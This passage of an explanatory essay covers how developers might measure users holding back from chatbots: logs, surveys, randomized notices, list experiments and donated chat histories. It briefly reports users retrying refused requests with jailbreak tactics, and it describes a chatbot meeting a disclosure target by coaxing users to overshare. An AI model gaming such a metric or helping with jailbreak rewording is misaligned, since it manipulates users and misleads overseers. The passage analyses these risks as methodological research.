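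In 87 of the 132 stories, the character edited the post or made a similarly moderate change. In 25, the character reacted more drastically by not posting, deleting the post or leaving Reddit. Participants still rated the tool's helpfulness "quite high" for all five designs.

The tool was meant to get people to remove details such as a name or a place, and doing so may be no more than sensible caution. It becomes a harmful form of self-censorship when good advice depends on the missing details. One participant imagined a woman who made her post so general that she received only general replies, much like Marta's colleague with the chatbot. Eighteen stories ended in avoidance, with the character deciding not to post at all. This protected her from being identified, but she got no advice either. To prevent unnecessary withdrawal of this kind, Krsek and colleagues recommend that such a tool suggest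 safer wording or another place to get help.

These stories are about fictional people, so they don't show how often real users would withdraw. The comic strips had already described the characters as worried, and a frightened woman closing her laptop makes a better story than one changing the name of her town in her post. The high average ratings also don't show what the people who wrote the 25 drastic stories thought of the tool. They may have rated it lower, or they may have found a warning helpful because it stopped someone from posting.

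## Which measurements could detect people holding back?

To detect a chilling effect, a developer needs measures that also cover people who left the product, gave no rating or never asked a question. The table lists the main measures to consider for each form of holding back. All of these measures can also change for reasons unrelated to fear.

| Form | What the measure records | What else could change it | Data needed |
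|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Sensitive questions per user, by subject | Seasons, news, a need that has passed | A list of all users and a subject label for each question |
| Avoidance | Share of users who return | Price, faults, a better competitor | Account activity over months |
| Avoidance | Moves to other tools | New features elsewhere, curiosity | Histories that users donate from several tools |
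| Self-censorship | Text typed and then deleted | Interruptions, second thoughts about wording | A signal from the text box |
| Self-censorship | Vaguer wording | Practice, memory features that make details unnecessary | Message text, or labels that the user's device assigns |
| Self-censorship | Use of temporary chats | Tidiness, a more visible button | A count of chats in each mode |
| Workaround | Rewording after a refusal | A misunderstood request, attempts at misuse | Refusals and the messages that follow them |
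| Workaround | Coded terms | Slang, habits from social media | Message text and an up-to-date list of codes |
| Workaround | Second accounts | Separate accounts for work and home | Links between accounts |

### Questions that stop coming

The most direct measure of avoidance is the number of sensitive questions per user. Marta's company could label each chatbot question by subject and count how many each person with access asked on each subject. Marta would have several questions about travel expenses and none about sick pay, but so would a colleague who is never ill. Because one person's zero is uninformative, only a change in the average across many people could point to a chilling effect.

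Return rates are easier to collect because they need no subject labels, but they would miss Marta, who comes back every week with her travel expenses. People may also drop subjects out of frustration. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected people's chatbot conversations and notes on how they turned out, quotes a participant who "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well."

Moves to other tools are harder to track, since a developer can't see a competitor's logs. Researchers can ask people to donate records from both services. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues did this for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which examined how often people use ChatGPT to answer paid studies on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Of 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories to an earlier project, 425 also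 donated their Prolific records, which let the researchers match chats to studies by time.

The same method could show whether people who stop asking a company chatbot about illness start asking ChatGPT instead. It would still miss some moves to other AI services. Sehgal and colleagues had no histories from those services, though 76.5% of the donors used one more than once a month. People with more to hide may also be less willing to donate their histories.

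### Text typed and deleted

Software can detect some self-censorship by recording when people start typing but don't send anything. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, measured how often this happened over 17 days in July 2012. Software in users' browsers monitored the text boxes for new posts and comments. If someone typed at least five characters and did not share them within ten minutes, the software counted this as self-censorship. It sent Facebook's servers only a record that the person had entered text, not the text itself or the keystrokes.

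Of 3.9 million users, 71% held back at least once. They abandoned 33% of the posts they began and 13% of the comments. The rate was 38% for posts to groups and 25% for posts on a friend's page. Das and Kramer suggest that people hold back more when they can't tell who will read a post, or when they doubt it is relevant to their intended readers.

The researchers acknowledge that false positives probably inflated these figures. Someone who left the computer to answer the door would count as a self-censor. So would someone who posted after eleven minutes, though they argue this person did hold back for a while. The measure also misses everything people decide not to say before they start typing, including Marta's question about sick pay.

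The count also mixes real losses, such as a student not announcing an event for fear of annoying friends, with deleted insults that nobody would miss. Das and Kramer therefore warn against simply trying to reduce the number.

A chatbot developer could learn the most from abandoned drafts by comparing users who happen to see a logging notice with users who do not. Interruptions should be about equally common in both groups, so a higher rate of abandoned drafts among users who saw the notice would point to the notice as the cause. To learn which subjects people abandon, the developer would also have to classify the drafts. Software could do this on the user's device and send back only the subject, but users who discovered that the company was analyzing their unsent text would have a new reason to be careful.

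### Vaguer wording and temporary chats

People can also send a message but leave things out. Software could label details such as a diagnosis or a date, and the developer could check whether users include fewer of them over time. Nobody could tell from the message Marta's colleague sent that she had left out her depression, but a drop in personal detail across hundreds of similar messages might be a sign that people are holding back.

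Automatic labels are less reliable for subtle differences. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings about chatbot responses, used a language model to classify what participants wrote next in about 2,000 cases. In a small human-checked sample, its labels matched human labels 86.7% of the time on whether a participant had questioned or checked the response, but only 60.0% on the exact behavior. Participants reported changing how they used chatbots, but the increase in questioning after a visible warning was not statistically significant in the logs. A shift from "my depression" to "a long illness" could be at least as hard for a model to classify.

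Many chatbots offer temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. If people use them more after a notice, they probably want privacy, but they are still asking their questions. Suppose sensitive questions fall by 300 a week in ordinary chats and rise by 300 in temporary ones. The users have lost little, and the private mode may have kept them from avoiding those questions altogether. But to check this, the developer would have to sort temporary chats by subject, which would weaken the privacy that made people choose them.

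### What people do after a refusal

Workarounds are easiest to observe after a refusal, because the log contains both the original request and the next message. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used such logs to study whether refusals drive people away. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a question in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev treated this variation as a natural experiment and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

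He studied 15 models in two public collections of conversations, some with more than one group of users. He had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal significantly reduced the chance that the user would send another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other six.

Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. Refusals mostly follow risky prompts, and people who send those tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. Without this comparison, a developer would have wrongly blamed refusals for most of the gap.

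The method assumes that, among similar prompts, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn his results. In six of the 13 combinations, the hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. The method also works poorly for very strict models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, so predictably that few of the prompts it answered were comparable to those it refused.

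People may keep chatting because they are retrying a refused request, so continued chatting is not necessarily a good sign. Among one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, refusals seemed to increase the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decrease. Of this group's non-empty messages after a refusal, 78% retried or escalated the refused request. Tactics typical of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) appeared in 17.3% of them, compared with 4.6% of messages after the model had complied. A reworded request can therefore come from a patient whom the model misunderstood or from someone trying to misuse the model.

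An ended chat is just as ambiguous, since a person may stop because the answer was good or because they gave up (*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, 2025). Kireyev's comparison deals with part of this problem, but he looked only at the next message, so he can't say whether people avoided the subject in later weeks. They might have reason to, since people in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) described feeling insulted and surveilled after chatbots refused them during conversations about mental health.

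A developer could follow accounts for a month after a refusal and count their questions on the same subject. This would take a lot of data, because refusals are rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sampled the two collections that Kireyev used and found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one and less than 1% in the other.

Coded terms are harder to count because users keep replacing them. The developer would have to link people by device or payment card to find second accounts, and that kind of tracking may have led people to open them.

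### Showing a notice to some users first

Most of these measures are ambiguous because the developer doesn't know what people would have done otherwise. Random assignment provides a comparison. Suppose a company plans to notify users that it logs their chats. It shows the notice to a random half of them now and to the rest three months later. Before the notice, users in both halves average 2.0 sensitive questions a week. Afterwards, users who were shown it average 0.8, and those still waiting for it average 1.9.

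The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that saw the notice:

effect = (0.8 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 2.0) = −1.2 − (−0.1) = −1.1

The notice therefore reduced sensitive questions by an estimated 1.1 per user each week. The remaining drop of 0.1 would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because a holiday was approaching.

Comparing only the later figures gives the same result here, since both groups started at 2.0. The subtraction is most useful when a company can't randomize. For example, if the law required the notice in only one country, users there might already have been asking more sensitive questions than users elsewhere.

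Without random assignment, the method depends on parallel trends. As *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines the term, the average change would have been the same in both groups if neither had received the notice. If exams were ending in the country with the notice and its users would have dropped to 1.5 questions anyway, the notice reduced their questions by only 0.7.

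The method also assumes that people do not react in advance. Suppose the press reports the plan early, and users who are about to get the notice have already cut back to 1.6 when the company takes its first count. The estimate is then (0.8 − 1.6) − (1.9 − 2.0) = −0.7, which misses the part of the chill that came before that count. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) distinguishes the decision to adopt a policy from the moment it takes effect. A company could therefore take its baseline from before the decision became known.

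Data from earlier weeks may not show which assumption has failed. According to *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026), groups that were already diverging may have been reacting early, following different trends, or both.

The comparison group can also hear about the logging. If its figure then falls to 1.4, the estimate shrinks to −0.6, even though more people are now holding back. Colleagues in one office would almost certainly talk, so Marta's employer would do better to randomize whole offices than individuals.

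Logging the comparison group's chats without telling them also raises an ethical problem. The company could instead randomly assign users to have their chats deleted after a day or kept for a year, and tell each group which policy applies to them. If the group with one-day storage asked more sensitive questions, the longer storage was probably holding people back. If it did not, users might not have believed the promise of deletion, as may have happened with the assurance of privacy in the Kazakh survey experiment.

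### Counting everyone, including those who quit

The company should divide the number of questions by everyone it assigned to a group, including people who have since left. Suppose 1,000 users see the notice, 600 of them quit, and the remaining 400 keep asking 2.0 sensitive questions a week. In the comparison group, 50 of 1,000 quit and the rest also keep asking 2.0 a week.

| Sensitive questions a week after the notice | Shown the notice | Not shown it |
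|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 | 1,900 |
| Per user assigned | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Per user who remains | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Among the users who remain, the notice seems to have had no effect. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but the notice then influenced who stayed. Counting everyone, including those who quit, keeps the groups comparable. However, this measures only the effect on questions to this product, and some who quit may be asking a competitor.

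The share of questions that are sensitive can hide a loss in the same way. If these users also asked 8.0 ordinary questions a week, sensitive questions made up 2.0 out of 10.0, or 20%. After 600 of them quit, the group averages 3.2 ordinary and 0.8 sensitive questions per user assigned, so the share is still 20%. The share can also fall when nobody is holding back. If a new feature doubled the ordinary questions to 16.0, sensitive questions would drop to 11% of the total, although people asked as many of them as before.

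Real effects may be much smaller than in this example, and smaller effects take larger trials to detect. If weekly counts vary between users with a standard deviation of 4, the company would need about 200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 1.1 questions, and about 25,000 in each group for a loss of 0.1. A large AI developer could easily run a trial that large, but most employers could not.

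A trial lasting a week or two captures only the first reaction. To follow later changes, a developer that adds a memory feature could leave a small random group without it for six months while giving that group every other update. If sensitive questions fell among people with the feature but recovered by the third month, most users had probably got used to it. A developer that shows everyone a notice on the same day has no comparison group and must rely on an interrupted time series like the one in the Wikipedia study.

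### Asking about what people left out

Satisfaction surveys could include the question "In the past week, did you decide against asking the chatbot something?" Follow-up questions could cover the subject, the reason and what the person did instead. If Marta had asked a friend in the personnel department, her answer would show that she lost little by not asking the chatbot.

Researchers have used diaries to record decisions to hold back soon after people make them. In *The post that wasn't*, Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues (2013) studied 18 Facebook users who reported things they had thought of posting but had not. According to Das and Kramer's summary, people did not want to argue, offend or bore others, or contradict the image they presented, or they found posting inconvenient. A survey needs to ask why people held back, because worrying about boring one's friends is very different from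 fearing punishment.

*I, Robot?* (2025) includes a diary that one of its authors kept while a system logged the author's everyday speech to personalize an AI communication aid. Over the first two weeks, the author increasingly avoided certain words, phrases and tones. The diary recorded this avoidance, while the log contained only what the author still said. The evidence comes from one person who was studying the subject, and keeping a diary may itself have made the author more aware of holding back.

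Survey questions should also distinguish complete silence from partial silence. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Futility Factor*, 55.3% of respondents to one survey shared no political opinions on Facebook, and another 24.3% shared only part of what they thought. Offline, the figures were 18% and 52.4%. If the survey had asked only whether people held back at all, the results would have been about 80% on Facebook and 70% offline, which would have hidden the 37-point gap in complete silence.

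Marta's employer could reach people who never open the chatbot or have given it up by drawing its sample from the staff list. An outside firm could collect the answers and report only totals. Non-users may say they never needed the chatbot, so it would help to ask where they take their questions about pay and illness. The firm should contact people soon after they stop using the chatbot, before they forget why they stopped.

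Written comments can reveal problems that a good rating hides. One participant in *MonitrLLM* sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, although the transcript contained no sign of failure. A comment box could also reveal a question the user held back, but only if the user thought to mention it.

### Hiding individual answers in a list

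Some employees won't admit that they fear their employer if a survey could identify them. A list experiment hides each person's answer. The company gives half its staff three harmless statements, such as "I used the chatbot on Monday", and asks only how many are true. The other half gets the same three plus "I avoided asking the chatbot something because a manager might see it." If the averages are 1.4 and 1.6, the extra 0.2 means about 20% of employees avoided asking the chatbot something for this reason, but nobody can tell which ones.

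*Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that this calculation assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change people's answers about the others, and that people report the total truthfully. The method does not protect anyone to whom all four statements apply, because an answer of 4 reveals that the sensitive one is true of them. Including a harmless statement that few people would call true makes this less likely.

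Sehgal and colleagues used the method to estimate how many Prolific workers had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of the 504 people they asked directly, 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 people each received two lists, and the researchers randomly chose which one would contain the sensitive statement. For each list, they subtracted the average count without the statement from the average count with it, and averaged the two differences. The estimate was 14.2%, which was not significantly higher than the 11.3% from direct questioning.

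Asking through lists keeps individual answers secret but makes the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval was 8.7% to 14.3% for the direct question and 9.7% to 18.7% for the lists, even though about four times as many people answered the lists. A small company could learn very little from a list survey.

A list also can't recover what people have forgotten. Among the 408 weekly ChatGPT users who donated usable records, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If they had behaved like the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed would have used ChatGPT on a study, about three times the estimate from the lists. The two groups were different people, and the donors may have had longer histories on the site. But the donors used ChatGPT on only 1% of their submissions, so many could have forgotten doing so.

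### How far could the missing answers change the average?

When some people don't answer, a company can calculate the highest and lowest possible averages. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees rate the chatbot, with an average of 4.3 out of 5, and the other 400 don't respond.

| Assumption about the 400 | Average for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All would give 1 | 2.98 |
| They would average 3.0 | 3.78 |
| They would average the same as the others, 4.3 | 4.30 |
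| All would give 5 | 4.58 |

If the company assumes nothing about the 400 who didn't answer, it knows only that the overall average is between 2.98 and 4.58. If it has reason to believe that they would average at least 3.0 and no higher than those who did answer, the range narrows to between 3.78 and 4.30. That belief needs evidence, such as interviews with a random sample of the 400. Getting answers from more people narrows the range most. With 950 answers averaging 4.3, it would be 4.14 to 4.34 even without assumptions.

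The same calculation works for a survey about holding back. If 60 of the 600 respondents say they avoided a question, the share for the whole company is between 6% and 46%. Anyone who reported only the 10% figure would be making an unstated assumption that fear did not affect who answered.

Such bounds require knowing how many people are missing. A company can count the employees who skipped a survey, but it has no way to count the questions people never asked, and that number has no natural maximum. Bounds can therefore show how large the error from missing ratings could be, but not how many conversations a chilling effect prevented.

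### Sorting conversations by subject without reading them

Sensitive questions have to be sorted before they can be counted. Anthropic's tool Clio, which also supplied the data for *Who's in Charge?*, sorts conversations without staff reading them. In the process described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a language model first summarizes each conversation, for example by its topic, and omits private details. The software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and uses them to group the summaries into clusters. Finally, a model gives each cluster a title and description and arranges the clusters under broader headings.

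To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters for private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

A developer could use such a tool in the trial of the logging notice. The developer would analyze each group's conversations separately, then divide the number of conversations on each subject by the number of users assigned to that group. Clio's published results would not cover Marta, however, because Anthropic excluded business customers.

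The tool can only cluster conversations that took place, and the privacy rules can make a subject people raise less often look like one nobody raises. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum cluster size. With that minimum, if chats about abortion fell from 80 to 30 in a sample, their cluster would disappear from the results.

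Privacy rules also restricted *Who's in Charge?* to single transcripts, which can't show that someone who asked about depression in March stopped asking in April. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent, and recommend combining it with user surveys and other research.

The Clio paper warns that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and can trace results back to accounts. Knowing this might make a user hold back, even if Clio's other uses were harmless.

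### Predicting satisfaction from behavior

Behavioral data do not help much if a developer uses them only to predict ratings. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how satisfied people were with AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Their main dataset contained 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. After each one, the user rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up.

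The researchers trained a language model to interpret each user's behavior, such as how long the overview was on the screen, which results the user opened and what they searched for next. The model classified each action as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, since the same action can be either. For example, someone may spend a long time on a web page because they found the overview inadequate or because it made them curious. The model then predicted a rating. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.37 for the best method that ignored behavior.

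The method is an advance in predicting ratings, but training also teaches the model to repeat their omissions. Part of the reward for each prediction was

reward = 1 − |predicted rating − user's rating| ÷ 4

Suppose someone searches for sick pay rules and reads the overview. She wants to search again with the word "depression" but fears that someone will see it, so she stops and rates the overview 5. A model that predicts 5 earns the full reward of 1, while a model that somehow recognized her hesitation and predicted 2 would earn only 0.25. The researchers also rewarded the model for interpreting individual actions correctly, but they took the correct interpretations only from examples where the predicted rating matched the user's own.

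Wang and colleagues propose using predicted satisfaction directly as a reward when training AI overviews. A developer could then score every search, including the many that nobody rates, but a search that someone was afraid to make would still have no score. Detecting holding back would require training the satisfaction model on something other than ratings, such as diaries of searches people decided not to make.

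## When does behavior mislead as well?

Behavioral records also have faults, and sometimes only a survey reveals them, so a developer that distrusts ratings can't rely on behavior alone. OpenAI had usage data as well as ratings when it tested the GPT-4o update, and it still launched the update.

### People do things they don't want to do

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Online platforms use the same reasoning when they take longer visits as a sign of happier users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this inference can be wrong even when a company only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

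Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self takes another item whenever the last one was tempting enough. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and whether to stay when the impulsive self has no pull. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. The expected length of a visit, in items, and its expected benefit to the reflective self are

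length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self into another. v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is interested, and W is what the user could gain by spending the time elsewhere. In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the rest. The user stays away if the benefit would be negative.

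Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Product | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| More worthwhile (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Even more tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.7) | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 0 | 0 |

Visits to the second and third products are equally long, but the second does its users twice as much good. If a company kept making its product more tempting, use would climb and then suddenly stop when users realized that a visit wouldn't be worth it.

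People in this model stay away to protect themselves from their own habits, and nobody is watching them. The model also assumes that they can judge in advance what a visit will be worth. It shows that behavior can mislead a well-meaning company, but not how often it does.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys. A company could check whether users are happier after longer visits, or ask how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they do spend. It could also compare the length of visits with the number of visitors, since long visits by a shrinking group are a warning sign.

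Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared revealed and stated preferences directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what people would engage with. The other was the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

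Twitter's own A/B tests had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But survey participants rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. The survey revealed a problem that measuring time spent on the site had missed.

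People's stated preferences are an imperfect guide too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so a platform with more to choose from might do better.

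A company may not have to choose between pleasant and healthy content. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that reduced the influence of the most prolific posters and the chance of seeing toxic posts. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly. The feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed it no less, which the researchers could not have learned from the posts alone.

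With chatbots, liking and wanting can diverge over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, and their emotional and social health was no better.

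Over the month, 23.0% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of dependency, though random variation in answers may have put some people in this group. A developer that counted only return visits could mistake such users for satisfied customers.

Kirk and colleagues also recorded one behavior, which was whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. About 44% did, and on average they were much sadder about parting than those who did not. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions, so saying goodbye evidently meant different things to different people.

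### A fall in use has several explanations

If employees ask a chatbot fewer questions about illness, they may be afraid, but they may also have found the answer, switched to a better tool or decided to rely less on a machine. Each explanation predicts something besides the drop in questions that a company can check.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What could mislead the company |
|---|---|---|
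| Fear | Questions return when the company stores chats for a shorter time, and people say they still want answers | Employees may not believe the new policy |
| A solved problem | Questions fall after the company publishes clear rules, and employees know what the rules are | The illness may have passed while the person was still afraid to ask |
| A better tool | Use falls for dull subjects too, and those questions turn up elsewhere | Fear can also make people switch |
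| Healthy restraint | People set their own limits and are glad they did | Some may call it restraint because they don't want to admit fear |

A change in behavior can have several causes at once. Suppose a company randomly divides its offices into two equal groups, each of which asks 500 questions a month about illness. It then tells one group that it will keep chats for a year and the other that it will delete them after a day. If the first group's questions fall to 300 and the second's to 420, the longer storage accounts for 120 of the lost questions. Each group lost another 80 that the difference in storage time can't explain. Those may reflect a mild flu season, or fear among people who think a day is long enough for a manager to read a chat.

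The reason a person doesn't ask about something can also change while the number of questions stays the same. Marta asked nothing about sick pay before her back operation because she feared the logs. Six months later she is healthy and has no reason to ask, so the log still shows no questions about sick pay. If the company waits until then to interview her, she might truthfully say that she doesn't need the chatbot for such things.

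### Logs leave people out too

Outside researchers usually depend on people who agree to donate their conversations. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of these users, 237 donated chats containing 464,687 messages in exchange for an extra $20. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

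The chats showed companionship use that a simple survey question had missed. Only 11.8% of all participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 92.9% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because someone who comes mainly for entertainment may still look for comfort now and then.

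The donors were not typical, however. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, donors were more willing to disclose personal things to chatbots, had used the service for longer and reported lower well-being than people who kept their chats private. The supplement's text also describes donors as more intense chatbot users, but in the regression it cites, more intense users were less likely to donate.

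Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences with a Heckman selection model. It first estimates each person's chance of donating from known characteristics. Someone who donated despite a low estimated chance probably had strong reasons that the researchers did not measure, and those reasons might also be related to well-being. The model therefore adds a correction to the equation for well-being:

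average well-being among donors = usual prediction + ρσλ

ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on donating and those on well-being, and σ is how much the influences on well-being vary. λ is larger for people who are less likely to donate, rising from 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance of donating to 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. If the two sets of influences are unrelated, ρ is zero and the correction disappears.

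This kind of correction is most reliable when it includes a variable that affects whether people donate but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. For example, researchers could offer a random half of participants $20 for donating and the rest $40. Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which were also in their equation for well-being. Their correction therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. The donation equation also left out willingness to disclose, even though more open people were more likely to donate.

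The correction also adjusts only for who donated. Participants chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages first, so someone could donate fifty role-plays and withhold the one conversation about suicide. A researcher who used donated chats to look for a chilling effect would probably overestimate how open people are.

Other collections have similar gaps. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) paid crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full histories, and 65.9% of the donors were men. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated 825,000 interactions, in which sensitive subjects such as health became much more common over time. But that trend covers only people willing to share their chats, who may be less guarded than other users. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that contributors to WildChat, a large public collection, got free access to ChatGPT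 in return for sharing their conversations.

Zhang and colleagues knew how their donors differed only because they had also surveyed people who did not donate. When people refuse to donate their logs, researchers can likewise ask them a few questions about why.

### Measuring people can make them careful

To count the subjects people stop raising, a company must keep some record of the subjects they do raise, and some people fear such records. Asking for ratings doesn't avoid this problem. Christakis reports that with at least two providers, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that companies kept feedback data for three to ten years, even if the user deleted the account.

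A randomized trial might not reveal a chill that the measurement causes, because both groups may hold back equally. Leaving a third group unmeasured wouldn't solve this, because the company would have no record of the topics that group discussed. It could still compare cruder figures that it needs anyway, such as the total number of messages, or have an outside firm survey all three groups.

This effect may be small. Tran and colleagues found that nearly half of the ChatGPT users they surveyed had discussed health with it and over a third had discussed their finances, even though most considered such conversations sensitive. But these people used ChatGPT despite their concerns. A company would still be wise to collect as little data as it can, although every method of collecting less involves a tradeoff.

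Some analyses report only totals, such as the privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Totals can hide changes when a few people account for much of the activity. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional use. Suppose 50 people each ask ten questions a week about depression and 500 others each ask one. If half of the second group stop and the first group ask five more each, the total is still 1,000, but the number of people asking has fallen from 550 to 300. A company should therefore count the people asking as well as the questions.

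A company that has only totals also can't connect a person's ratings with their behavior. Voncken (2025) compared a survey about ChatGPT with donated usage logs without linking any person's answers to their logs. This protected the participants, but such data can't show whether the people who gave high ratings were the ones who dropped a subject.

Asking users for consent before measuring their behavior gives them control, but the most worried people are likely to refuse. The company would then be studying the chilling effect mainly among people who don't mind being measured. It should at least publish the share of users who refused and check whether that share rises after bad news about privacy.

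Deleting chats quickly limits what anyone can read later, but it also removes the record needed to measure changes in behavior. If a new law makes abortion riskier to discuss, a company that has deleted last year's chats can't count how many were about abortion unless it had already chosen that as a category to track. Removing identities makes it harder to follow the same person over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tried to follow WildChat users through scrambled internet addresses. After excluding addresses that people probably shared, it had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. In such data, a person whose address changes looks like one user who left and another who arrived.

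Counting on the user's own device keeps the text private, but nobody else can check whether the software labeled a question correctly. The device can also add random noise. In a method known as randomized response, each device reports truthfully half the time whether its user asked about illness that week, and otherwise answers yes or no at random. If 10% of users asked, about 30% of the answers will be yes:

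0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

The company can work backwards to the 10%, but it can't be sure about any individual. It also needs about nine times as many users to estimate the share with the same precision. A large AI developer could find that many, but Marta's employer probably couldn't.

### A product can meet its target by encouraging oversharing

If a developer rewards its staff or its model for increasing the number of sensitive questions users ask, that number may rise for bad reasons. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

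The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests one way behavior can mislead. Participants with warm versions of the model felt 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information than those with cold versions. The subject mattered more, and by the fourth week people assigned to talk about personal matters were 9.3 points more comfortable than those assigned to talk about politics. But their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations may have taken the place of something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

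Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being, and that the gap was wider among those more willing to disclose personal things. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbots lowered well-being or unhappy people confided more. The title of Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) suggests that the first explanation may be right, but in either case a developer can't assume that more disclosure means happier users.

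A developer can make the measure harder to game by counting the sensitive questions users raise themselves separately from those the chatbot prompts. Suppose people ask an average of 2.0 sensitive questions a week without prompting. After a redesign, the chatbot often asks how they are feeling, and the average rises to 2.6, but 0.8 of those are prompted. Unprompted questions have fallen to 1.8, so people may be holding back slightly more. A good chatbot sometimes needs to ask about health, so the developer should also find out whether users were glad to have answered.

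A developer that wants as many sensitive questions as possible has more reason to coax people into talking than one that only wants people to ask as freely after a logging notice as they did before it. A developer could also keep the measure out of the model's training and use it only as a check, though managers might still game it if their bonuses depended on it.

### Which disagreements deserve an investigation?

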